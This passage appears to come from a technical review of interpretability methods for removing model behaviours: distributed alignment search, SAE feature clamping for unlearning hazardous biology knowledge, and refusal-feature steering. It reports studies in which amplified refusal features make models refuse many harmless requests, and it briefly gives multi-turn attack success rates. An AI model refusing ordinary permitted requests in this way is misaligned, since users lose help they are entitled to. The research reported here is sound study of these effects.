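Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model reads "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model uses the position of the repeated name to avoid that name, so swapping in the position from a sentence that begins with "John and Mary" should make it answer "John". Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the neurons of a middle MLP layer and another in the residual stream. In some of their training pairs, the position was the same, so the answer should not change.

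The middle column below shows how much the model's preference for the correct name falls. At 100%, the model would on average no longer prefer either name. A part of a direction is disconnected if later computation can't read it. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that three important attention heads can't read it.

| What the swap replaces | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
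|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, even though that part had no effect on its own. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part, and it was close to the direction that those attention heads are most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78). They consider it a faithful representation of the position.

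The MLP result held on test sentences with new names and templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain it. Subspaces with 100 dimensions had the same problem. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random matrices. They also found such directions for stored facts. Swapping an MLP activation along one direction made GPT-2 XL complete a sentence with the wrong object, but swapping the whole activation had a negligible effect.

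Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that these effects can still be meaningful. As Tanyel and Ayvaz quote them, they would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The toy network shows why the label "illusory" is disputable. Its three axes can be replaced with the perpendicular directions v, (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The second direction is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the third is dormant, because it affects the output but doesn't vary with the input. In these coordinates, v carries the signal and h₃ is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions.

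Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network but argue that it is real in a language model, where an equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP's neurons and the residual stream. For removing a behavior, the −8% is more informative than either label. If replacing everything in the MLP doesn't weaken the behavior, the model probably normally produces it through other components, which an edit inside the MLP may leave intact.

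### Why can a part have more effect than the whole?

Replacing just the residual-stream direction in the table lowered the preference by 140.7%, while replacing the whole residual stream lowered it by only 123.6%. This is puzzling because the whole stream includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens.

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the whole change in the activation, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. If the output responds roughly linearly, then

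effect of swapping the whole state = w·Δ

effect of swapping along a unit vector d = (w·d)(d·Δ).

The separate effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole change. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole change exactly when the other directions' effects add up to a negative number, pushing the output the opposite way.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway swap has a larger effect than the whole-state swap because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs don't differ there. The larger effect therefore isn't a sign of a cleaner representation of the variable.

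If θ is the angle between Δ and w, one direction can have at most (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times the effect of the whole state. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3. An objective that always rewards a larger effect, as cross-entropy does until it saturates, will favor directions near this maximum.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their reference was whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation from the source and requires no training. Just before the output, this has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction could. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the reference across models. When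 they changed only the loss, to squared error relative to the reference effect, the trained direction came within 3.0% of the reference in the median case, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

Deeper inside the network, whole-state patching usually has a smaller effect because other token positions also carry information. DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. Training DAS with a squared-error loss to match the effect of changing the whole input did little to reduce this excess. The excess mostly disappeared only when DAS was trained to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site.

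In one example, Qwen 2.5 0.5B had to judge the sentiment of a movie review. Swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had about 10% of the effect on the output that changing the input had, while swapping only a DAS direction there had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect fell to 9%. The learned direction had worked mostly by making later heads attend more to the verb.

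DAS also changed the output at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the input. They match a concern that Grant and colleagues (2026) raise about interventions that push a model's internal states off their usual distribution. They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect behavior and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. Checking only the size of the edit wouldn't detect a pernicious divergence, since a DAS swap is never larger than the natural difference between the two inputs.

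This complicates comparisons that rank methods by their effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. When CausalGym subtracted each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, the median ratio was above 1 only for the two smallest of nine models. In the drug-name study, the trained direction changed many more answers than the average difference did. Without whole-state swaps on the same pairs, it is hard to say whether the trained direction located the shortcut better or just had an inflated effect.

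Whole-state patching replaces everything at a site, so it is a reference for the size of an effect but not for selectivity. A useful subspace should affect the target about as much as the whole state does, without changing other behaviors. The untrained difference of means met the first condition fairly well inside the network, with 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching. This is mildly reassuring about refusal directions, which researchers usually compute the same way. But Tanyel and Ayvaz measured swaps in models without chat training, and they caution that the numbers don't carry over to ablation. They leave open whether an edit trained to remove a behavior might suppress it by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

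### How flexible should the search be?

DAS can only rotate the activation space, so it will miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. A more flexible map could find such a variable, but it could also find variables that aren't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect score with such flexible maps is therefore not evidence of what the model has learned. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

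Sutter and colleagues point out that restricting the search to linear maps avoids this problem. But it doesn't prevent inflated effects, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found with a single direction.

A linear search can also fail outright. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for the carry digit in addition in two versions of OLMo-3 7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and the final model, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. Simple classifiers could partly detect the carry in the activations. At the end of the prompt, they were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

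Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems. Swapping the carry should have changed one digit of the answer and left the others unchanged. The table gives results on 64 new pairs.

| | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dimensions in the subspace | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| Exact predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

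A carry has only two values, yet the learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. By the k/d estimate, a subspace that large contains about half of a random feature's squared length, so swapping it also swaps much of what else differs between the two problems. In the fine-tuned model, the swap had the intended effect of changing the target digit in only 1.6% of cases, but it changed at least one other digit in 37.5%.

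Replacing whole activations didn't work either. Dalton copied them in a later layer, at the eight tokens before the relevant calculation, but the model never produced the complete predicted answer. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the swap covered, or stored nonlinearly. Dalton notes that the failure could also come from the choice of location, poor optimization, or the assumption that the model uses a carry as the written method does.

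## How selective is clamping sparse autoencoder features?

Unlike distributed alignment search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without a hypothesis or matched pairs of inputs. It learns a dictionary of features from ordinary text, and the researcher then looks for features that match the unwanted behavior. Clamping those features can suppress much of a model's knowledge of a topic or make it refuse requests more often. The side effects have often been substantial, partly because a feature may not match the concept the researcher has in mind.

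### From encoder to clamp

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalizing active features, so only a few features are active at each token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing SAEs with 20 to 200 active features per token, out of the thousands in each dictionary.

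The reconstruction is never perfect, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. To clamp a feature, a researcher encodes h, fixes the feature's entry in z at a chosen value, decodes the result and adds e back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out these steps in full. Everything except the clamped feature cancels, so for a feature with activation a, direction d and clamp value c, the result is

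h′ = h + (c − a)d.

Adding the error back preserves whatever the dictionary failed to capture, including any part of the unwanted concept. In the two-neuron example, the activation (2, 1) contains two units of the unwanted feature A and one unit of B. If the encoder detects only 1.5 units of A, the reconstruction is (1.7, 0.6) and the error is (0.3, 0.4), which is the missing half unit of A. Zeroing A and adding back the error gives (1.1, −0.2), which still contains half a unit of A. Clamping A to −0.5 would remove A completely, while clamping it to −5 would leave 4.5 units in the opposite direction.

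Zeroing a feature resembles directional ablation, but the two subtract different amounts. Directional ablation subtracts the whole projection onto the direction. Zeroing subtracts a, which the encoder computes with separate weights and which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. Other clamps differ mainly in what they do to inputs where the feature is inactive:

| Intervention | Change if the feature is inactive | Change if its activation is a |
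|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | none | −a·d |
| Set to c at every token | c·d | (c − a)d |
| Set to c only where active | none | (c − a)d |

Clamping a feature only where it is active can therefore leave most text unaffected, even with a large negative c. How selective the clamping is depends on how reliably the feature stays inactive on text where the researcher wants to preserve the model's behavior.

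### Removing hazardous biology knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested clamping on WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. They used two Gemma chat models with about two billion parameters each. The first model answered 44% of the questions correctly. Because some of those answers could have been lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

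The first test used a single feature that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the unmodified model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature to zero or −5 had no noticeable effect. At about −20, roughly twice the magnitude of the feature's highest recorded activation (10.88), the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell only when the clamp value went below −30.

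Zeroing may have failed because other features, or the reconstruction error, carried the same information. A negative value can outweigh their contribution without removing it. The edited model was also confident in its wrong answer, but we would expect it to be uncertain if the edit had only removed knowledge. When Farrell and colleagues reordered the options, the edited model got 19 of the 24 versions wrong. For other questions and features, the number wrong ranged from 2 to 24, while random guessing would get about 18 wrong.

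Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the second Gemma model and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text while training it to keep its activations on ordinary text. When both methods lowered WMDP-bio accuracy to similar levels, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but seemed to increase loss on web text less. They concluded that the side effects of clamping were similar to or larger than those of RMU.

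The multiple-choice controls covered US history, geography, computer science and human aging, chosen as subjects unrelated to biology. They would not detect a loss of harmless biology knowledge, which clamping a natural selection feature probably damages most.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the clamp needs the right direction. They used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but clamped randomly chosen features. This worked much less well in the second Gemma model and added more loss, but in the first it worked about as well as clamping the biology features. In the first model, the biology features seem to have served mainly to detect biology text, and almost any large change to the activations at those tokens was enough to produce wrong answers.

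### Clamping only when a condition is met

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* that feature activations were rarely exactly zero, so clamping a feature whenever it was active meant clamping too often. Their first method, Clamp Prime, slightly raises the activation threshold for clamping. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses the biology features only as a trigger. When one exceeds the threshold, the method clamps a single other feature, which an automatic labeling system had associated with refusal, to a large negative value.

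They tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a base model without chat training. The table gives the best setting they found for each method. The last column is their combined score, which multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy the model keeps on MMLU by the share it loses on WMDP-bio.

| | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
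| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest score because it brought WMDP-bio accuracy closest to the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy the most. The methods removed different amounts of knowledge, so the table doesn't show which would do the least damage if they all removed the same amount. The differences are also small. The MMLU test had about 725 questions in four subjects, so Refusal Clamp's 3.6-point drop corresponds to about 26 questions.

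Khoriaty and colleagues point out that their choice of data may favor clamping. They selected features by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology, but they trained RMU to preserve activations on Wikipedia text. RMU may therefore have trained the model to forget all biology. Still, conditional clamping can get close to a fine-tuning method on this test, which the 2024 clamps had not clearly done.

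The name "Refusal Clamp" is somewhat misleading. Pushing a refusal feature far below zero is unlikely to make a model refuse, and a base model has not been trained to refuse. More likely, the clamp disrupts the model's output whenever the trigger fires. When Khoriaty and colleagues searched for text that would make the edited model give the original answers, it kept producing gibberish. If the clamp works this way, its selectivity comes almost entirely from the trigger, and the clamped feature need not be related to biology.

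### How benchmarks score removal

*SAEBench* turned Farrell and colleagues' procedure into a standard score. The test picks features that are often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on Wikipedia text, and clamps them to negative values wherever they are active. It measures accuracy only on questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. It tries several settings for each SAE and discards any that lower MMLU accuracy below 99%. The score depends on the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining settings.

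Suppose one setting leaves 40% of the hazardous answers correct and keeps 99.5% of the MMLU answers, while another leaves only 10% of the hazardous answers correct but keeps 95% of the MMLU answers. The benchmark excludes the second setting because it loses too many MMLU answers, and uses the 40%. This compares efficacy at a nearly constant level of damage, so an SAE can't score well just by damaging the model. But the limit applies only to the MMLU categories in the test, so the benchmark does not measure damage elsewhere.

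An SAE can get a good unlearning score without isolating the concept, because pushing a few features far enough can change the behavior even if many others also represent the concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore include tests that set features to zero, which removes a concept's influence only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation. The test trains a classifier for each of several related classes and zeroes the features most important to one class. The score is the effect on that class's classifier minus the largest effect on any other, much like Quirke's score for attention heads. A companion test, Spurious Correlation Removal, checks whether zeroing features can remove a bias from a classifier.

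These two tests may not be reliable enough to rank SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the benchmark by repeating tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, scoring artificial SAEs whose true quality was known, and checking whether scores distinguished stages of training. At their standard settings, both tests failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends not using them to evaluate SAEs. The benchmark's other scores were noisier than researchers had assumed, so small differences between SAEs probably mean little.

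### What happens when refusal features are clamped?

Joad and colleagues wanted to see what the refusal directions for their 11 categories have in common. In a Gemma and a Llama model, they looked for SAE features that were active more often on requests the model correctly refused than on harmless requests it answered. They measured this activity just before the model began its reply.

A small core of features appeared across the 11 categories. Many other features appeared in only one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers or for short replies like "I don't understand". Each direction may combine the same core features with different specialized ones, which could explain why directions with modest cosine similarities had such similar effects. Several of the shared features were polysemantic. The same feature seemed to represent harm in one dataset and the model's limited abilities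 in another. This may make it harder to adjust one type of refusal through its specialized features alone.

To test whether the features affect behavior, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of each category's top ten features and added the result to the activations. The original model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones in their test set. In Gemma, refusal rose to 71–100% for harmful requests and 65–100% for harmless ones. In Llama, adding the features for requests about crime raised refusal to only 59% for harmful requests but to 98% for harmless ones. Random features had much weaker effects, so the chosen features do influence refusal, but amplifying them didn't make refusal more selective.

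Amplifying a refusal feature can also damage abilities unrelated to refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini and clamped one refusal feature to a high value at every token. They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, and with a method that makes 64 attention heads attend more to that prompt. The table gives refusal rates on one set of requests and accuracy on three benchmarks.

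| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

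The lower clamp value lowered accuracy by 10 points on MMLU and 12.5 points on GSM8K. The higher value cut GSM8K accuracy by more than half. The model never refused a benchmark question, so these losses came from wrong answers. On MMLU, for example, it chose option C far more often than any other.

Attention steering and the lower clamp value produced almost the same refusal rate on harmful requests, so they allow a fairly well-matched comparison between intervening on heads and intervening on a feature. Their losses on MMLU and GSM8K were also nearly equal, so the finer intervention, clamping, didn't protect general ability noticeably better. The clamp caused fewer refusals of harmless requests but lowered TruthfulQA scores more. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 43% of the time on average against the clamped model, compared with 68% with attention steering and 56% for the unmodified model.

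These losses are much larger than those from removing the refusal direction, which barely changed general benchmark scores. But the two edits differ in more than sign, because removal sets one coordinate to zero, while a high clamp adds a large vector at every token of every input, including math problems. O'Brien and colleagues found evidence that the losses come from clamping rather than from refusal. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, benchmark accuracy sometimes fell even further. In Llama 3.1 8B, they also found that clamping a refusal feature raised refusal of harmful requests from 60% to 80% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%.

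One remedy is to clamp only when a separate classifier flags a request as risky. Ordinary math problems would then be unaffected unless flagged, but clamping would still cause side effects on every flagged request.

### Why a feature may not match the concept

An SAE learns a dictionary that reconstructs activations well with few active features, and those features don't necessarily match human concepts one to one. One common mismatch is feature splitting, where several features each cover part of a concept. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes a case that comes from the design of most SAEs. Their feature activations can't be negative, so they can't represent "male" and "female" as opposite values of one feature, and may learn two separate features instead. Zeroing the "male" feature would then leave half of the model's gender information in place.

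Another mismatch, feature absorption, occurs when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate "pig" and "mammal" features needs both to be active whenever a pig comes up. It can learn to activate only one by including the mammal information in the "pig" feature's direction and leaving the "mammal" feature inactive for pigs. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of such words but not the other 5%, for no obvious reason. Clamping that feature would miss those words, and a test on a few typical examples probably wouldn't show it. The amount of absorption depends on the SAE's design, and the designs that reconstruct activations best are not the ones with the least absorption.

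A concept can also share a feature with other concepts or be missing from the dictionary. If it is missing, its information stays in the reconstruction error, which clamping adds back. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, argue that developers usually know in advance which concept they want to remove, so they should use that knowledge when training the SAE. Their method learns which classes each feature serves, so a developer could zero only the features exclusive to one class. They tested it on images, and part of their evidence comes from Targeted Probe Perturbation, one of the two tests that Chanin advises against.

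Massive activations cause a different kind of distortion. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations lay along a single direction. Massive activations are the reason for this, and an SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (8, 0). Two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 5, reconstruct it as

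(4, 3) + (4, −3) = (8, 0).

The two features' second coordinates cancel, so the original activation is zero in that direction. Zeroing the second feature leaves (4, 3), which halves the dominant coordinate and adds three units to the other. Delisle and Tan found that the loss of this cancellation explains most of the damage. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

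When Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much damage zeroing them did, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained on the same model from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A researcher who picks features this way may therefore be clamping features that are specific to one training run. Total variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, doesn't reveal this problem. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

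Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterward solved much of the problem. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma 2 models were much less affected, with 87% and 92% matched before the fix, so this distortion is probably not the main reason for the side effects in the Gemma unlearning experiments.

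### Clamped features or simple directions?

If a developer already has examples of the unwanted behavior, computing a difference of means takes much less compute than training an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, along with prompting and fine-tuning, on a large set of concepts. In the steering test, a model must follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Prompting did best, and SAEs scored lower than simple baselines, including the difference of means.

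Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the SAEs did badly partly because their features had poor labels. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the best matches for each forum. For several forums, clamping these features scored about the same as the benchmark reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting still did better. As a check, they tested 100 random features with their existing public labels, and these scored about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

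Several differences could have contributed to the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate clamp value for each feature, while Wu and colleagues used one value for all features. The new labels also described simpler concepts, which raised the scores for prompting too. The LoRA figure comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only features that matched a tag well, so they never had to steer toward a concept that the dictionary lacked. The study therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that SAEs contain such a feature for every behavior a developer might want to remove. It also needed labeled examples, which a researcher could have used to compute a difference of means directly.

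Changing the SAE or how researchers use it can narrow the gap. Zhu and colleagues allowed feature activations to be negative, so one feature can represent both ends of a scale, such as male and female. Across four models, these features matched or outperformed the difference of means. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimizes a combination of SAE features instead of clamping one. The method steered answers toward six levels of cognitive complexity, such as "understand" and "evaluate", and had the best AxBench-style score on five of them. On "understand", it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for optimizing the activations directly and 0.752 for a simpler steering vector. On "evaluate", it led the next-best method by only 0.01.

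These comparisons mostly measure how well a method adds a concept to an answer while keeping the answer fluent and relevant. They don't measure the effect on the model's other knowledge, which matters more for removal. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe clamping as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. A more informative test for removing knowledge would compare SAE clamping with a direction computed from biology and non-biology prompts, a comparison Farrell and colleagues suggested in 2024.

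## Which is more selective when both are tested on the same behavior?

Few experiments remove the same behavior from the same model both by ablating components and by ablating directions. In the best-known one, SAE features were much more selective than neurons, but part of the gap may come from how neurons were defined. Later work suggests that neurons and features can be about equally selective, and that ablating either weights or directions works poorly when researchers choose them without checking what else they affect.

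### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell professors from nurses. Its input was the activations of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, as the model processed short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. On this set, the classifier's answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4%.

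Marks and colleagues used a method they call SHIFT to remove the classifier's reliance on gender. They inspected the 67 SAE features that most affected the classifier and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

They couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none had a recognizable meaning. Instead, they used the labels of the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that mattered most for gender, which gave the neurons an advantage. They also picked 55 features this way, which makes the comparison fairer. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

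| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features, chosen by inspection | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. Relative to that baseline, ablating the features removed 89% of the classifier's reliance on gender, and ablating the neurons removed 38%. This large difference in efficacy makes it hard to compare how selective the two interventions are.

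Profession accuracy depends partly on the gender cue being removed, so it doesn't measure side effects independently. The classifier gives one answer per biography, and for a male nurse or a female professor, the answer that matches gender is the wrong profession. Weakening the gender cue therefore tends to raise profession accuracy. Damage should be easier to see among male professors and female nurses, for whom gender and profession point to the same answer. With four groups of equal size, accuracy on these two groups is profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

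By this formula, accuracy on that half was 99.3% before any edit, 92.5% after ablating the features chosen by inspection, and 98.7% after ablating the neurons. The seven-point loss with features probably comes from the classifier no longer using gender rather than from damage, because the classifier trained on balanced data also gets only 92.4%.

Ablating 55 units of each kind doesn't equalize the amount removed. If gender information is spread over many neurons, the top 55 hold only a small part of it. A better-matched experiment would be to keep ablating neurons until gender accuracy had also fallen to 54%, then compare the damage.

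Marks and colleagues also used different substitute values, setting features to zero but neurons to their means. This probably explains little of the gap, because most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so their means are usually close to zero. Zeros and means also had similar effects on the math heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, but the same team later repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B, where ablating neurons worked even less well. Ablating 43 neurons chosen with labels raised gender accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered profession accuracy from 67.7% to 65.1%. The neurons most involved in detecting gender were also useful for detecting profession. Ablating 43 features chosen the same way lowered gender accuracy to 53.7% and raised profession accuracy to 80.8%.

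In the larger model, however, ablating 43 features chosen by inspection lowered accuracy on cases where the two cues agree. It was 77.5% by the formula above, compared with 95.6% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining the classifier on the original biased biographies, with the features still ablated, restored this accuracy without bringing back the reliance on gender.

### What counted as a neuron?

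Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they studied: the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and the residual stream. Neurons in the usual sense are inside an MLP, and the layer's output matrix mixes all of them into every output coordinate. Ablating one output coordinate therefore removes part of many neurons' contributions, much as the faulty code that Huang found removed part of every attention head's contribution. So the "neurons" in the gender test were closer to arbitrary directions than to components.

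Arora, Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They used another test from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which the model must match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". In the original test on Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 "neurons" accounted for only half.

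In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, then checked the top-ranked set in two ways. Ablating everything outside the set should leave the preference for the correct verb intact, and ablating only the set should destroy it. Sets of MLP neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates. Sets of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than sets of neurons, but this gap closed when the researchers used a better method to estimate effects. With that method, about 200 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly.

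A single neuron can also have a specific effect. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could change the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas) in most cases by scaling one neuron's activation, so the model could evidently still identify the state.

These results weaken the case that neurons are a poor unit for removing a behavior. But they measure how few units control a behavior, and a small set of neurons could still affect other behaviors. We also can't infer from the verb test how true neurons would have done on the gender classifier.

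### How far does the gender result generalize?

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated the gender test with specialized SAEs. They further trained general SAEs for Pythia-70M on text similar to five sample biographies, so that the SAEs would include features rare in ordinary text. Ablating features from these specialized SAEs gave a profession accuracy of 90.2% and a gender accuracy of 53.4%. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, up from 76.0% with the general SAEs.

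Muhamed and colleagues also include a row for neurons in their table, but all three of its figures are identical to the original ones. They say they tried between 1 and 200 neurons, whereas the original experiment used 55, so the figures seem to have been carried over rather than measured again. The study is useful evidence about SAEs but probably not a second comparison with neurons.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested what happens when features are missing by cutting the general dictionaries to an eighth of their 32,768 features. Profession accuracy reached only 80.5% and gender accuracy stayed at 68.2%, not much better than the 75.5% and 73.2% for neurons. A specialized dictionary of the same reduced size did almost as well as the full one, at 89.6% and 52.2%. The advantage of features over neurons therefore depends heavily on whether the dictionary contains the right features.

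Karvonen and colleagues automated the method by having a language model judge which features are irrelevant. It worked on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and on a second dataset of product reviews. With newer SAE designs, features from a single layer were enough, while the original experiment had needed SAEs throughout the model. These tests compared SAEs with one another, not with neurons.

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the biographies are too easy a test because much of the gender signal comes from single words such as "she". Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the token embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer. Ablating only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84%, but worst-group accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% for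 the ten.

The SAEs may not have been necessary. In the post, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% without any edit to the model. According to the post, this dataset can't show whether SHIFT is a good method. Features that detect particular words have an obvious advantage when a few words carry the unwanted signal, but they may have less of one on a behavior that depends on a whole conversation.

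### Blocks, neurons and features on the same tasks

Li and Subramani compared different grains on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they estimated every unit's effect on 1,000 examples and kept the units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of them. They then zeroed this set. Their specificity gap is

(drop on a task from zeroing its own set) − (average drop on that task from zeroing another task's set).

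A gap near zero means that removing another task's components hurts a task about as much as removing its own. Averaged over five models, the gap for attention heads and MLP blocks was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to estimate the effects. For individual MLP neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

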